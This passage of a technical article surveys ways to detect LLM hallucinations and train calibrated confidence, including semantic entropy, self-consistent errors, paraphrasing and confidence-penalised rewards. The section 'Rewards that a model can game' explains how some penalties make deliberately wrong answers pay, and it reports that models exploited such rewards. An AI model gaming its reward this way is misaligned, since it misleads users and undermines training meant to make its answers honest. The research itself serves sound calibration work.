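A different approach is to ask the question several times and see how much the answers vary. Counting different wordings would exaggerate the variation, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group answers by meaning. They draw ten answers and put two in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model or a smaller model trained for this task. If P(c) is the share of probability in group c, then

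semantic entropy = −(sum of P(c) × ln P(c)).

Semantic entropy is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and ln 10, or about 2.3, if ten equally likely answers all differ in meaning. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes named the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a similar but wrong one, G12D. Farquhar and colleagues call such arbitrary errors confabulations.

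The tests covered six models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed on the exact wording. A version that only counts the answers in each group did about as well, so the method also works on a commercial model whose probabilities aren't available.

The method requires generating ten extra answers per question and comparing them. Long answers take more work, because a program has to split them into separate claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers to those questions. The researchers did this for 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 wrote about 21 people.

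Semantic entropy assumes that a model that knows the answer will keep giving the same one, which suits trivia questions but not open requests. A model that knows a digit of pi can make several different true statements about it, and semantic entropy treats that variety as uncertainty, as answer clustering did in the pi experiment. The grouping can also be too strict. When asked when a television service started, a model sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date, and the method flagged this as a confabulation even though the answers agreed.

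### Errors that every sample repeats

Agreement between samples shows that the model puts most of its probability on one meaning, but not that the meaning is correct. The samples all come from the same model, so they don't independently confirm each other. If the training data often repeated a myth, or the model has learned a faulty rule, every sample can contain the same error.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an answer a self-consistent error if it is wrong and fifteen further samples all have the same meaning. They compared how well various methods detect these errors and errors that vary between samples, using four models and two sets of questions:

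| Method | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

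Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition, because these are the errors on which all samples agree. Their frequency matters more. As models in the Qwen and Llama families grew, errors that varied across samples became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

Some of this consistency comes from the sampling temperature. Tan and colleagues used 0.5, which favours likely answers. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, and the choice depends on a single token. All fifteen samples would match the likelier answer 4% of the time at a temperature of 1, but 40% of the time at 0.5. Sampling at 1 would show more of the model's uncertainty.

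It wouldn't expose a myth that the model learned from its training data. A second model can help if it learned different errors. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The probes in the table do need to be trained on questions with known answers.

Training models to reason at length may make the problem worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent. It also cites a 2026 study by Ding, which drew 50 answers per question from several models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when over 80% of its answers agreed.

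### Varying the wording of the question

Sampling the same prompt repeatedly also misses errors that depend on how the question is phrased. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) sample answers to several paraphrases of a question, such as "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" They convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and use the total variance of the vectors as the measure of uncertainty.

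For GPT-3.5 on 1,000 trivia questions, sampling six answers to one wording of each question gave an AUROC of 0.79, and sampling one answer to each of six wordings gave 0.85. The AUROC of semantic entropy also rose, from 0.76 to 0.80. The only extra work is writing the paraphrases. With twelve samples, the chat version of Llama 2 improved from 0.79 to 0.84, but the base version only from 0.875 to 0.881. Cox and colleagues suggest that later training made the chat model more sensitive to wording. All three models are old, and the gain may be larger or smaller for newer ones.

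The researchers also split the variance into a part between paraphrases, which they call epistemic, and a part within each paraphrase, which they call aleatoric. This split differs from the one pair prediction makes. A model that hasn't learned a digit of pi may spread its guesses evenly over all ten digits however the question is phrased, so the variance between paraphrases is zero even though the model doesn't know the digit. Each part alone predicted wrong answers almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.87 for both when they drew three samples from each of four paraphrases. That makes sense for trivia questions, where nearly all variation in the answers comes from ignorance.

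### Training the model to state its confidence

Asking a model how sure it is takes only a few tokens. The standard early reference is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). One of its methods is to ask the model whether a proposed answer is true and use the probability of the reply "True". Another is to train the model to predict whether it will answer a question correctly. According to Ahdritz and colleagues, these predictions remained accurate on new kinds of question, where larger models did better than smaller ones.

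More recent work builds stated confidence into reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a guess costs nothing, as on the tests that reward guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and subtract a penalty for being far from the truth:

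reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

### Rewards that a model can game

Other penalties can reward the model for answering wrongly on purpose. If we double the penalty, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12 on average. The model can do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0, which scores 0. With log loss as the penalty, deliberate errors score higher on average whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

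In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which rewards prevent this and reported that models exploited the others on practical datasets. They also designed rewards that push a model towards caution. In one of these, a model that states confidence q earns q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, stating 90% lowers the average reward by 0.13 compared with stating 70%, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.05. Under the reward that Damani and colleagues use, either mistake lowers it by 0.04.

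Stating a confidence is closely related to declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues' scheme gives one point for a right answer, nothing for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rescales this to keep the penalty finite and averages it over all thresholds t. Suppose we multiply the points by 1 − t and the model answers only when its confidence q exceeds t. A correct answer then earns an average of q − q²/2 and a wrong one earns −q²/2. Doubling these values gives exactly the reward of Damani and colleagues. Training with that reward is therefore like training the model to decline correctly at every threshold, and the user can choose the threshold later.

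### How well trained confidence works

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed to answer. They trained another copy on 15,000 maths problems. The calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, calculated by grouping answers into ten bins by confidence.

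| Training data | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | the same, plus a separate model that predicts correctness | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | reward with confidence penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Maths | reward for correctness only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
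| Maths | the same, plus a separate model that predicts correctness | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Maths | reward with confidence penalty | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The penalty greatly improved calibration, bringing the error to 0.03, and barely reduced accuracy. But a model that stated 62% confidence for every HotpotQA question would also be almost perfectly calibrated. Its average squared error would be about 0.235, compared with 0.21 for the trained model, so the trained model's stated confidence was only slightly more informative than a constant. On new datasets, the trained model's confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

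The model wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty, so its answers to HotpotQA questions averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 for the model trained on correctness alone. Leaving out the analysis reduced the average to 113 tokens but raised the calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09. By contrast, *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

All of this requires a grader, a program or person that can tell right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA answers by exact text matching and used a program to check answers to the maths problems. Neither method would work for a request such as "Tell me about digit 5641 of pi", because a grader that expects "7" would mark "It's odd" as wrong. Pair prediction needs no grader and can handle such varied answers, but penalising an error that all the answerers share requires a grader with a reliable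 answer key.

### Comparing the methods on one question

Digit 5641 of pi shows how the signals differ. Suppose that the digit is 7 and that people give the same mix of answers as before. One model has not learned the digit and another has. A third learned from people who all used a table with a misprint, so it answers 4. Suppose also that such misprints affect one in fifty of the digits a model has learned, and that the model can't tell which. These figures show what each method would report if it worked as intended:

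| Signal | Not learned, "That is 7" | Learned, "It's odd" | Misprint, "That is 4" | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C from a pair predictor | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | one scoring run |
| C from an ordinary model that copies by habit | low | low | low | one scoring run |
| Semantic entropy | 2.19 | 0.69 | 0.69 | about ten more answers |
| Variance between paraphrases | 0 | 0 | 0 | paraphrases and more answers |
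| Stated confidence, trained with a correct answer key | 10% | 98% | 98% | a few tokens to about 150 |

Semantic entropy ranks the unlearned digit correctly, but it isn't zero for the learned one, because "7" and "odd" are different answers that are both true. None of the signals identifies the misprint. The stated confidence of 98% allows for misprints on average, and if they affected a recognisable kind of question, a model trained with the answer key could learn to lower its confidence on those questions. The pair predictor could not learn to do this, because the people who supplied its answers all trusted the same table.

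Semantic entropy is the easiest choice for short factual questions when the model is available only through a company's interface. If it is a chat model, paraphrases are worth adding. A developer who can train the model and has thousands of questions with reliable answers should train it to state its confidence. Pair prediction suits requests with many good answers and no answer key, if knowledgeable people can answer each request twice.

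Showing an answer to an ordinary model is easy to try anywhere, but the model first needs to be checked for copying. The user can ask for something that varies freely, such as a random number or the result of a coin toss, and show the model someone else's independent answer. If the probability of that answer rises sharply, the model is copying, and a similar rise on a factual question is weak evidence of what it knows.
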